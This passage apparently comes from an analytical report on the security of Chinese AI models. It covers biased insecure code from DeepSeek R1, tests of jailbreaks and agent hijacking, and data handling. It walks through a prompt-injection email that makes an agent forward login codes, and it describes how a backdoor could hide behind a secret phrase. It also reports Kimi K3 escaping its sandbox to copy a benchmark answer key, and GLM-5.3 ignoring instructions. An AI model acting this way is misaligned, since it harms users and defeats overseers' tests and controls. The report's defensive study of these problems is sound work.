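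CrowdStrike had much more evidence than this one example, however. Its list of phrases appears to combine 12 types of customer with nine places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each, and to add 13 named organisations, which would make 121 versions (12 × 9 + 13). Tibet would then appear in 12 of them, with 3,000 answers in total. Comparing those with the 3,000 answers to prompts that mentioned the same customers but no place or group would reduce the standard error to about one percentage point. An average effect of three points would then be hard to attribute to chance, especially since there would be only eight such comparisons.

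CrowdStrike said that Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong had significant effects, and it may have based this on pooled results of this kind. It did not publish those results, or say how it tested for significance or whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons. It is therefore reasonable to think some effect exists, but its average size is unknown.

CrowdStrike assumed that irrelevant phrases should make no difference to the security of code. But *The Language of Security* (2026) found that small changes in the wording of a request, and in the position of the words, significantly affect how often open models write insecure code. Collecting more answers would not solve this problem. To show that politics is responsible, a tester would need to compare Tibet with a place that is equally remote but not politically controversial in China, such as Bhutan. Apart from the United States and the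 Islamic State, every place or group on CrowdStrike's list is connected with a Chinese political dispute.

### Sabotage or a side effect

CrowdStrike said it did not have enough information to determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It considered a side effect of political training more plausible. Training R1 to comply with China's content law may have taught it to associate names such as Falun Gong with something bad. When such a name appeared in the system prompt, the association may have worsened R1's work in general, including its code.

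CrowdStrike described this as a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject unexpectedly changes how a model behaves on other subjects. Betley and colleagues had demonstrated the effect earlier in 2025 by training models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. CrowdStrike suggested that political training might instead lead to insecure code, but its experiment did not test this.

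The *Washington Post* had listed three possible explanations: sabotage on government orders, the model giving rebels bad code on its own, or training data in which code connected with places like Tibet is scarcer or worse. The third would require neither sabotage nor political training.

Several details count against sabotage. The largest published effect involved the Islamic State, which is hardly a special target of Beijing. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers, whom a Chinese intelligence agency would presumably most want to reach. The Tibetan payment program was not valid PHP, so a programmer would have found the error before using it. These details do not rule out a clumsy attempt at sabotage, but they make a side effect more likely.

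One result does not fit the political explanation well either. CrowdStrike found that one of the smaller models trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger biases than R1. Yet when Naseh and colleagues tested those smaller models, they censored almost nothing. If political training caused the flaws, its effect on code would have had to pass to the smaller model without most of the censorship. Another possibility is that smaller models are easier to distract with irrelevant information.

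Some people described the findings as if CrowdStrike had established intent. VentureBeat wrote of DeepSeek: "It built it. It shipped it. It said nothing." Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, said the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. Uren thought that was not entirely justified on technical grounds. DeepSeek had not answered the *Washington Post*'s request for comment when Tom's Hardware covered the story.

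### Tests of later models

The contractor Booz Allen tested four newer Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026, using the same opening sentence as CrowdStrike. It reported that when it told the models the code was for a US federal agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20 per cent for MiniMax M2.5 and 5 per cent for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The score did not change for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18 per cent for Claude.

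These results only partly replicate CrowdStrike's. Booz Allen also ran prompts about Tibet and Falun Gong, but published no figures for the security of that code. Its score is also a different measure from CrowdStrike's percentage of vulnerable answers, so the 130 per cent for Qwen cannot be compared with the 43 per cent for R1.

The samples were small. Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, a gap it attributed to refusals. If the scored answers were spread evenly over the five models and 27 versions of the prompt, each combination would have seven or eight. Booz Allen repeated important tests up to 15 times but gave no margins of error, and chance could account for a change as small as DeepSeek's.

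Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that there was not enough evidence to draw conclusions about Chinese models as a class. He also thought the prompts were unnatural because a real government employee would be unlikely to state their employer this way. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is good testing practice. A representative also said that the company had used the Chinese models online rather than running them on its own machines, so the hosting services may have influenced the results. None of the four Chinese developers responded to Fox News.

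Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these particular triggers. Like CrowdStrike, he suspected that the flaws were a side effect of political fine-tuning, and he expected the difference to be fairly small in practice. Booz Allen, which sells services for testing AI models, said it had no proof that the flaws were intentional but still recommended banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure work.

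In October 2026 the company Hirundo published a more direct test. It ran a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder on its own computers and asked it thousands of times to build the same web service, in which users log in and store a secret. Luria described how the researchers then attacked every working service with ready-made exploits, so the result did not depend on an AI judge. The attacks succeeded against 70 per cent of the services requested for an American defence contractor and 59 per cent of those requested for a Chinese one, according to 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*.

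With 190 services for each customer, that gap is about 2.3 standard errors, similar to CrowdStrike's Tibet example. Hirundo also reported that services for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 per cent more likely to leak users' secrets. Even when the prompt asked for secure code, the American contractor's services were still 27 per cent more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's.

Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's political alignment, and all three differences disappeared. This is the best available evidence for CrowdStrike's explanation, because Hirundo changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. But the alteration might also have disrupted a planted behaviour, as fine-tuning often does. Hirundo sells this kind of modification, and it tested one fairly small model on one application.

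### How this differs from a planted backdoor

R1's behaviour is far less reliable than a well-made backdoor. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases with no trigger, and nearly three quarters of its answers for the Tibetan control system passed the security check. Many phrases shifted the rate by different amounts. An attacker could not rely on R1 to produce a particular flaw for a particular victim. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this behaviour.

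An administrators' page without a login exposes people's data to any criminal who finds it, whether the model left out the login because of sabotage, political training or ordinary error. Self-hosting the model or running it in a sandbox does not prevent this.

A prompt can contain a sensitive word even if the user doesn't type one. Uren thought DeepSeek users should be fine if they avoided Tibet and similar subjects. But Heim pointed out that a coding agent may read the licence notice at the top of a file, which often names the company or government agency that owns the code. A Taiwanese manufacturer or a Uyghur charity would struggle to keep its name out of its files.

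Still, ordinary mistakes are the larger risk. At R1's baseline rate, a project made of ten independent pieces of code would have an 88 per cent chance of containing at least one vulnerable piece, compared with 96 per cent at the Tibet rate. Western models also make many such mistakes. In a test of four recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, only 24 to 36 per cent of answers both worked and avoided the security flaw that each task was designed to expose (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*). Companies therefore need to check AI-written code for security whichever country the model comes from.

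This case gives some support to Huang's argument for openness. CrowdStrike could rule out DeepSeek's filters as the cause only because it had the weights. CrowdStrike advised companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it. A company would need about 400 answers with the customer's name and 400 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one CrowdStrike reported for Tibet.

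## Resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks in US government tests

CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo measured flaws in the work a model does for its own user. Agent hijacking is a different problem, in which an outsider hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, and the agent carries them out. Any attacker can use it, unlike a backdoor, which serves whoever planted it. CAISI found the hijacking weakness in DeepSeek's models in 2025, and in 2026 found much less of it in a model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer.

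### How an attacker hijacks an agent

Suppose an employee asks an agent to read the morning's email and draft replies. The agent can search the mailbox, open files and send messages. An attacker has sent the employee what looks like an ordinary invoice, but has included a paragraph telling the agent to find the latest login code and forward it to an outside address.

The software fetches the email and adds its text to the model's input, which already holds the company's standing instructions and the employee's request. The model receives all of this as one stream of text. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to prioritize instructions from the company and the user, but the model learns this from examples and may not do so every time. If it treats the attacker's paragraph as an instruction, it writes one command to find the code and another to send it, and the software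 runs both with the employee's permissions. The agent may then go back to drafting replies, and the employee may notice nothing.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes agent hijacking as a new form of an old security problem, in which a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from outside data. The attacker only needs to put text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a public web page. An attacker in any country could therefore hijack an agent built on a Chinese model such as DeepSeek or an American one such as Claude.

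A model's score on a hijacking test is poor evidence of whether it contains a backdoor. A developer could build a backdoor by training a model to ignore malicious instructions in emails unless they contain a secret phrase. That model would do well on the test as long as the testers did not happen to use the phrase. A model that follows malicious instructions from anyone would do badly, even if it had no backdoor.

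American models are also vulnerable to hijacking. In experiments published in January 2025, CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the more resistant models, in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. The best existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Specialists from CAISI and the British AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, the best of which succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks, developed for an office setting, also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments.

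A later, larger contest gave a similar result. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and that they succeeded at least once against every model. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on a resistant model often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was not true.

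Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can test attacks on a private copy as often as they like, without a provider noticing and closing their account. Defenders can test the model the same way, which is part of Huang's argument for openness, but each company that runs the model has to apply what the defenders learn.

### The 2025 results for DeepSeek

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation covered three DeepSeek models. CAISI reported that agents based on the most secure, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed users' login credentials to the attacker.

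A ratio of 12 could mean 12 per cent against 1, or 60 against 5. TechRepublic published some of the rates behind the ratio. DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, about nine times the US models' rate of 4 per cent. TechRepublic wrote only "R1", which could mean the original model or R1-0528. It also reported comparable gaps for phishing and running malware, but not the rates.

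Even a 4 per cent success rate is a serious risk for an agent that reads email from the public, because an attacker can send more than one message. If each attempt succeeded independently, five messages would give the attacker about an 18 per cent chance of at least one success at the American rate and a 90 per cent chance at DeepSeek's. Real attempts are less independent. When CAISI tried each of five attacks on Claude 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, the rate would have been close to 100 per cent, so some of the attacks must have failed nearly every time.

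CAISI also found that, with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models. TechRepublic gave ranges of 95 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 per cent for the US models. CAISI's 94 per cent is just below TechRepublic's range for DeepSeek, so the two sets of figures probably do not measure exactly the same thing.

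CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Its announcement compared DeepSeek with US "frontier" models on hijacking and with US "reference" models on jailbreaks, but did not list the models behind each figure. Of the four US models, only gpt-oss is open-weight, so a company that has decided to run a model on its own computers cannot choose the others. It would learn most from a direct comparison between R1-0528 and gpt-oss.

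Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The results supported a warning against putting DeepSeek's 2025 models in charge of an email account, but they covered only one developer's models. They also did not show that DeepSeek had made its models weak on purpose. A developer that put less effort into training against hijacking would get similar results, and an intelligence service would gain little from a weakness that any criminal could also use.

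### The 2026 results for GLM-5.2

On 16 June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face later used to analyse the attack on its systems. CAISI completed its assessment of the model on 8 July and published it on 17 July, four days before Bessent's threat and Huang's reply. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and called its performance on safeguards and security "mixed" (CAISI, 2026).

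GLM-5.2's hijacking results were much better than DeepSeek's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a private test called HijackEval, in which an agent works with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI collected 31 attacks that were publicly available online. It used four malicious tasks and hid the instructions for each in an email, a calendar event or a document. For each of the 12 combinations, it used one set of scenarios to find the attack that worked best against the model, then measured that attack on a separate set.

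None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Choosing the best attack for each model made this a harder test than using one standard attack for all. But CAISI did not state how many scenarios it used for the final measurement, so readers cannot calculate how high the true hijacking rate might be.

Developers can train a model to resist published attacks, so CAISI also used an automated system that wrote new ones, one at a time, and searched for those that worked best on each model. CAISI ran this search five times per model, with one malicious task and one route. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably more robust against agent hijacking attacks than other open weight models". The hedge is reasonable because the tailored attacks covered only one of the 12 combinations of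 task and route.

CAISI compared the two developers' models with different American models, so this result and the 12-fold figure for DeepSeek cannot be combined to measure progress. GLM-5.2 still shows that a Chinese model need not share R1-0528's weakness. Anyone who applied DeepSeek's 2025 figures to all Chinese models in July 2026 was ignoring a newer CAISI result.

#### How CAISI ran the models

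CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek model it used for comparison from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using the developers' APIs. The results therefore describe the model that a self-hosting company would get, and Z.ai could not have altered the model's behaviour if it had noticed that the tester was American. CAISI warned that tests through an API could give different results, especially on security, so these scores may not apply to customers who use Z.ai's own service.

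CAISI tested a version of GLM-5.2 compressed to 8 bits per weight because Z.ai appears to use that version for its customers. It checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two standard tests. A company that compresses the model further would have to repeat the security tests, because compression can change a model's behavior. In R1, it brought back some of the censorship that Perplexity had trained out.

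In the security tests, CAISI ran Opus and GPT-5.5 with the filters that their developers normally place around them. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without extra filters, because people who self-host them would start that way. This is a fair comparison of what customers get by default, but it does not show how much of the gap a company could close by adding the guardrails that Huang recommended.

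#### Jailbreaks and refusals

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past a refusal might still have received little useful help. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step and had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

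These refusals mainly protect people other than the user. In a jailbreak, the user is trying to misuse the model, so a company that lets only trusted employees use it has less to fear from jailbreaks than from hijacking. Jailbreaks are a greater concern for a company that offers the model to the public. Refusals won't reliably stop a determined criminal, who can download the weights and alter them to remove the refusals. CAISI therefore treated its jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

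Anthropic found much weaker safeguards in the next version, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, but the result is compatible with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 readily built attacks when no malicious purpose was stated. Anthropic's result concerns what GLM-5.3 will do for its own user, so it is not evidence that the model became easier to hijack.

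### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

The British AI Security Institute and CAISI tested K3 before Moonshot released its weights, and ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. In the first test, K3 had to turn 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

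The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize K3 for actions that would have set off alarms.

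K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. This is a reason for concern about criminals with a copy of K3, but it is not evidence of a backdoor, because K3 was following the testers' instructions. The institutes did not report whether an outsider could hijack an agent built on K3. CAISI updated the published findings on 12 August, after the weights were released, but they still covered only cyberattacks and the safeguards against them.

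*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), an independent study, scored models' answers to a fixed set of 313 jailbreak prompts, with lower scores meaning more resistance. K3 scored 0.048, close to OpenAI's older GPT-4o at 0.053. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.032 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.203, so the Anthropic model resisted these prompts less well than either Chinese model. In CAISI's 2025 test of other models, the American ones were far more resistant. Agarwal's test did not tailor attacks to each model, and developers can train against a fixed set of prompts, but the contrast is a reason not to rank countries by a single jailbreak score.

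Agarwal also found that K3 failed to answer 70 per cent of the harmless prompts in one test when used through Moonshot's own service, largely because a filter blocked them, while another company's copy of the official weights refused 4 per cent. Some of the difference might also come from the model's reasoning, which was on in the first setup and off in the second. Agarwal gave the models no tools, so the audit does not show how K3 would handle hidden instructions as an agent.

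### Kimi K3's shortcut in a Frontier Security test

On 5 August, the American startup Frontier Security announced that K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the internet while the company was testing it on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), K3 copied the test's answer key from GitHub and read the solution from it. It did not break into anyone's system to do this.

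Frontier Security blamed K3's escape from its sandbox on the model's lack of guardrails, while the British AI Security Institute blamed the way Frontier had configured the test (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark*). The institute had an interest in the answer because its sandbox software was involved. RANE's *china moonshot ai escapes sandbox during testing* (2026) attributed the escape to a network misconfiguration in that software. Ticong's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026) also described a dispute over both the model's behaviour and the test environment.

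Both explanations can be true. A correctly closed network would have kept K3 offline whatever it tried, and a model that respected the purpose of the test would have solved the task even with the network open. The first point is more useful to a company that relies on a sandbox, as Huang suggested, because the company can check its network settings before giving an agent any work, while it cannot check every shortcut the agent might take.

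K3's conduct does not look like a planted backdoor. It used the open connection to get the answer to Frontier's task, which helped its test score but had no obvious value to Moonshot or the Chinese government. The file it copied was already public on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The coverage describes no trigger for the behavior. Training that rewards a model for correct answers could produce the same habit, because copying an answer can earn the same reward as working it out. OpenAI's models had gone much further that July when they broke into Hugging Face, and that was explained without a Chinese backdoor.

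The security company Irregular later found that Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, repeatedly ignored instructions in tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate simulations, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. A model that ignores its user's instructions is risky to use as an agent, particularly if it is also good at attacking computers. But disobedience alone doesn't show that a model has a backdoor.

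### The Action Plan's instruction on backdoors

In July 2025, the White House asked CAISI in America's AI Action Plan to assess adversaries' AI for "backdoors and other malicious behavior". CAISI released the DeepSeek results that September and presented them as a response to the plan. Its summary of its duties included "potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems but did not mention backdoors.

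The instruction remains in force, though the administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page on CAISSI lists among the center's tasks evaluating adversaries' systems for "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". The addition of "covert" brings the wording closer to the strict definition of a backdoor.

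The table lists the main assessments of Chinese models that the centre published between the Action Plan and the autumn of 2026.

| Published | Models | Subjects of the published findings |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, official Chinese narratives, adoption |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship, adoption |
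| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, hijacking, jailbreaks and refusals |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the British institute) | Cyber capability, refusals |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability |

The hijacking tests address the Action Plan's concern about security vulnerabilities, and the censorship scores its concern about foreign influence. When CAISI announced the first five assessments, it reported no result on backdoors, positive or negative. The full GLM-5.2 report has no section on them either. Fasano and colleagues describe the September 2026 assessment of GLM-5.3 as a test of cyber capabilities. They quote its conclusion that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model in that field, which is not evidence of whether Z.ai had hidden anything in it.

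CAISI could have done at least a limited search for backdoors, because it held the weights of GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It could have run a scanner like Microsoft's, or compared how the model behaved when the prompt named a federal agency and when it named a foreign one. CAISI does not mention doing either in the descriptions of its tests. Such a search could have found a crude trigger, but it could not have ruled out a well-hidden one.

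The government may have looked for backdoors without publishing what it found. NIST assigns the centre to work with the intelligence community on evaluations, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attached a classified annex to its November joint report with the Select Committee on the CCP on Chinese models. In the public part, the committees warned that the models' "behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This warning describes a limit of testing and could apply equally to models with and without backdoors.

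## Where users' data goes

A hijacked agent can send a user's files to whoever wrote the hidden instructions. American officials who worried about Chinese models and users' data usually feared that the Chinese state would obtain it. Whether the state can obtain a user's text depends mostly on who operates the computers that run the model, so two people using the same weights can face quite different risks.

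### One prompt in three arrangements

Suppose an employee of an American company pastes a confidential contract into a chatbot that uses a DeepSeek model, and asks for a summary.

If the employee uses DeepSeek's own app, the contract goes to DeepSeek's servers. Encryption can protect it in transit, but the servers have to decrypt it before the model can process it, so DeepSeek can read and store it. In its privacy policy, updated in February 2026, DeepSeek (2026) told users that "we directly collect, process and store" their personal data in China. It keeps what they type for as long as they have an account and may use it to train its models. It also reserves the right to share data with law enforcement agencies and public authorities. American companies also hand over customers' data when a court orders them to, but an order to DeepSeek would come from Chinese authorities, whose powers include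 those under the 2017 intelligence law, and an American customer would probably never learn of it.

DeepSeek's API works in much the same way. An American company can build a product that forwards its customers' text to the API, and those customers may see only the American brand. DeepSeek's policy does not cover these customers' data, and DeepSeek leaves the American company to tell them what happens to it.

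Alternatively, an American company such as Microsoft can run a copy of the weights on its own servers. The contract then goes to Microsoft, which can read or store it within the limits of its agreement with the customer. American courts can order Microsoft to produce whatever it has kept. A Chinese agency could still demand the contract from DeepSeek, but DeepSeek would not have it.

If the employer runs the weights itself, the contract need not leave its network. Its own administrators can still read the text, and courts in the countries where it operates can demand it. Christakis concluded in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that self-hosting also frees an organisation from relying on DeepSeek's security. But many companies would struggle to run the largest models on their own machines. The instructions for running K3 with the program vLLM use two servers if the chips are Nvidia H200s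 (vLLM's *Kimi K3*). A company that rents such servers also has to trust their owner.

### DeepSeek's privacy policy

The best evidence that DeepSeek's service sends data to China is the company's own first policy for Western users, which referred to "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Christakis wrote that this version did not specify where DeepSeek stored data, but the law firm Ropes & Gray, which read the policy in January 2025, had already noted the storage in China in its briefing *DeepSeek* (2025). The firm added that DeepSeek could share information with advertising and analytics partners.

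The early policy also listed the patterns and rhythm of users' typing, which can help identify a person. DeepSeek later removed this item. It told South Korea's privacy regulator that it had drawn up the list before deciding what to collect, and that it had never recorded anyone's typing, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*.

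### The China Mobile code

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP claimed that DeepSeek sent Americans' information directly to the Communist Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). In 2019 the US government had barred China Mobile from operating in the United States because of its links to the Chinese state.

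The China Mobile part of the claim comes from Feroot Security, a Canadian company that examined the login page of DeepSeek's website. Tau (2025), in *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company*, reported that Feroot had found a heavily disguised script there. The deciphered script contained links to China Mobile systems for checking users' identity and appeared to collect details of the device used to log in. Two academics, Serge Egelman at Berkeley and Joel Reardon at Calgary, confirmed that the links existed.

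Neither Feroot nor the academics saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America. They could not rule out that other users' data was sent there, and Reardon thought the code was probably active for some users or login methods. Feroot's chief executive found it hard to believe the code was accidental. DeepSeek may simply have used China Mobile to verify the phone numbers of customers in China.

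The committee conceded that the extent of any transmission was unconfirmed, but its headline claim was much firmer. If the code ran for some Americans, it would have sent details of their logins and devices, and nobody reported finding conversations in that data. DeepSeek did not answer Tau's questions, and neither Tau nor the committee reported that the company had removed the code. The link to China Mobile probably matters less than the storage policy, because the Chinese state can demand the conversations directly from DeepSeek.

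### The open database

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Its researchers listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses and reached the database within minutes. One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. The entries included secret keys for DeepSeek's systems and users' chats in readable text.

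Wiz also thought an intruder might have been able to copy passwords and other files from the server, depending on how DeepSeek had set it up. Wiz did not try this and only listed what the database contained. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz did not establish whether anyone else had found it first.

This was a failure to secure data that criminals could have exploited as easily as a government. It is still a good reason not to send confidential text to DeepSeek, because customers of a hosted service depend on security that only the operator can check.

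### The iPhone app

NowSecure (2025), which sells security tests for mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's app on real iPhones and recorded its traffic. The app had switched off an Apple protection that stops apps from sending sensitive data without encryption. It sent some registration and device details unencrypted, including the phone's language and operating system, so anyone with access to the network could have read or altered them. It encrypted some other data with an outdated method and a key written into the app, where an attacker could find it. NowSecure also recovered a username and password from a file on the phone, though an attacker would normally need the unlocked phone in hand to reach that file.

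The chat address that NowSecure listed for the app was one for encrypted connections, and NowSecure did not report that the app sent conversations unencrypted.

The app also sent device data to Volcengine, a cloud business owned by ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. One Volcengine address led to a machine in the United States, on an American telecoms company's network. NowSecure warned that a company could pass data on to China from such a machine, but it could not see what happened to the data after it arrived. Krebs on Security (2025) noted that NowSecure could not tell whether DeepSeek was only renting ByteDance's cloud or sharing data with ByteDance more widely.

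NowSecure urged companies to remove the app and did not expect a quick fix. Its tests covered the iPhone app as it was in early February 2025, and it had not analysed the Android version when it announced the findings (NowSecure).

### What regulators found

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission went further than NowSecure because it could question DeepSeek. It found that between 15 January and 15 February 2025 DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States, without asking the users or mentioning it in the privacy policy. One recipient, the ByteDance cloud business Volcano, which NowSecure called Volcengine, had received the text of users' prompts and details of their devices.

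DeepSeek acknowledged these transfers, but said it had used Volcano's services to fix security weaknesses and improve the product, and that Volcano operated separately from the rest of ByteDance. The commission replied that sending the prompts was unnecessary. The transfers are stronger evidence than the China Mobile code because a regulator established that prompts reached a second Chinese company, and DeepSeek agreed. The commission did not report that ByteDance had misused the prompts or passed them to the government.

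Radio Free Asia reported the commission's estimate that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million users. The commission may have multiplied the app's roughly 50,000 daily users by 30 days. If so, it counted the same person up to 30 times, and the number of different people was much smaller.

DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano on 10 April, according to Radio Free Asia, or 10 March, according to Asia Business Daily. It also let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. On 28 April it returned to the Korean app stores, which it had left in February. The commission had not yet verified that the prompts already sent to Volcano had been deleted (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded in November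 2025.

The new Korean policy still named the four foreign recipients, so the changes gave users more information and choice without keeping their data in Korea. Nam Seok, who headed the commission's investigation division, pointed out that ChatGPT and similar services also send data abroad. He objected that DeepSeek had not told users or obtained their permission, according to *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*.

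European regulators achieved less. According to Christakis, Italy banned DeepSeek's service within 72 hours and 13 European jurisdictions opened investigations. The company at first denied that European law applied to it. It later appointed a representative in the EU, but it did not offer to store Europeans' data outside China. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores, and both declined.

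Christakis also thinks some regulators used the wrong legal argument when they accused DeepSeek of breaking the EU's rules on transferring personal data abroad. Those rules apply when a company already subject to EU law exports data to someone else, but DeepSeek's users send their text to China themselves. The EU's other rules still apply, including the duty to keep data secure.

None of these investigations covered the services of Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai. Customers of those companies would have to start from each company's own policy, and they cannot judge from DeepSeek's record how well the company follows it.

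### Why weights cannot send anything

To answer a question, a program on the user's computer loads the weights into memory and turns the question into a list of numbers. It multiplies these numbers by the weights and adds the results, layer by layer, to get a score for every token that could come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

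A model's weights cannot contact another computer. They only supply numbers for a program's arithmetic, and the program has to open any network connection through the operating system. A model can write a web address or an upload command, but this is only text unless other software acts on it. A company can check this by loading a model onto a server and then unplugging the server from the network. The model will keep answering questions.

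Data can therefore leave a self-hosted system only through the software around the weights. That software can come from the model's developer, the person who made the copy, or the company that runs the model.

### Program code shipped with a model

A new model may have a design that existing programs for running models do not support. In that case, the developer can publish extra code alongside the weights. Users have to turn on a setting called trust_remote_code to run that code, which then has the same permissions as the program that loaded it. Malicious code could copy every prompt to an outside server, even if the weights were harmless.

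DeepSeek-R1 required this setting. *DeepSh\*t* (Martin, Stangl and colleagues, 2025), written for the security company HiddenLayer, found nothing overtly malicious or suspicious in the code. Protect AI scanned the official release as soon as it appeared and reported no backdoors or other vulnerabilities in the files. It used "backdoor" to mean harmful code or a tampered design, and such a scan would not find any trigger DeepSeek had trained into the weights.

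vLLM's recommended command for K3 turns on the same setting. This is an ordinary requirement for a new model and no reason in itself to suspect Moonshot. It does mean that a company following the instructions gives code from Moonshot's repository permission to run on its servers, which Huang's picture of downloading a model and customising it leaves out.

This risk is easier to control than a hidden trigger because programmers can read the code. HiddenLayer and Protect AI warned that the owner of a repository can change it at any time, so a company should review one version and keep using that copy. Once the makers of a widely used program have reviewed the design and added their own support for it, users can turn the setting off.

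A flaw in LMDeploy, another program for running models, took that choice away. Versions 0.12.3 and earlier always turned the setting on, so a malicious repository could run code on a server without the server owner's agreement. Rapid7 lists version 0.13.0 as the fix. The flaw did not depend on a model's country of origin.

### File formats that run code

Some files can run code as soon as a program opens them. One example is pickle, a format that Python programmers have long used to save models and that can hold instructions as well as numbers.

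The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. DeepSeek released R1 in this format, and vLLM's command for K3 loads the same type of file. A company can refuse to load files in any other format.

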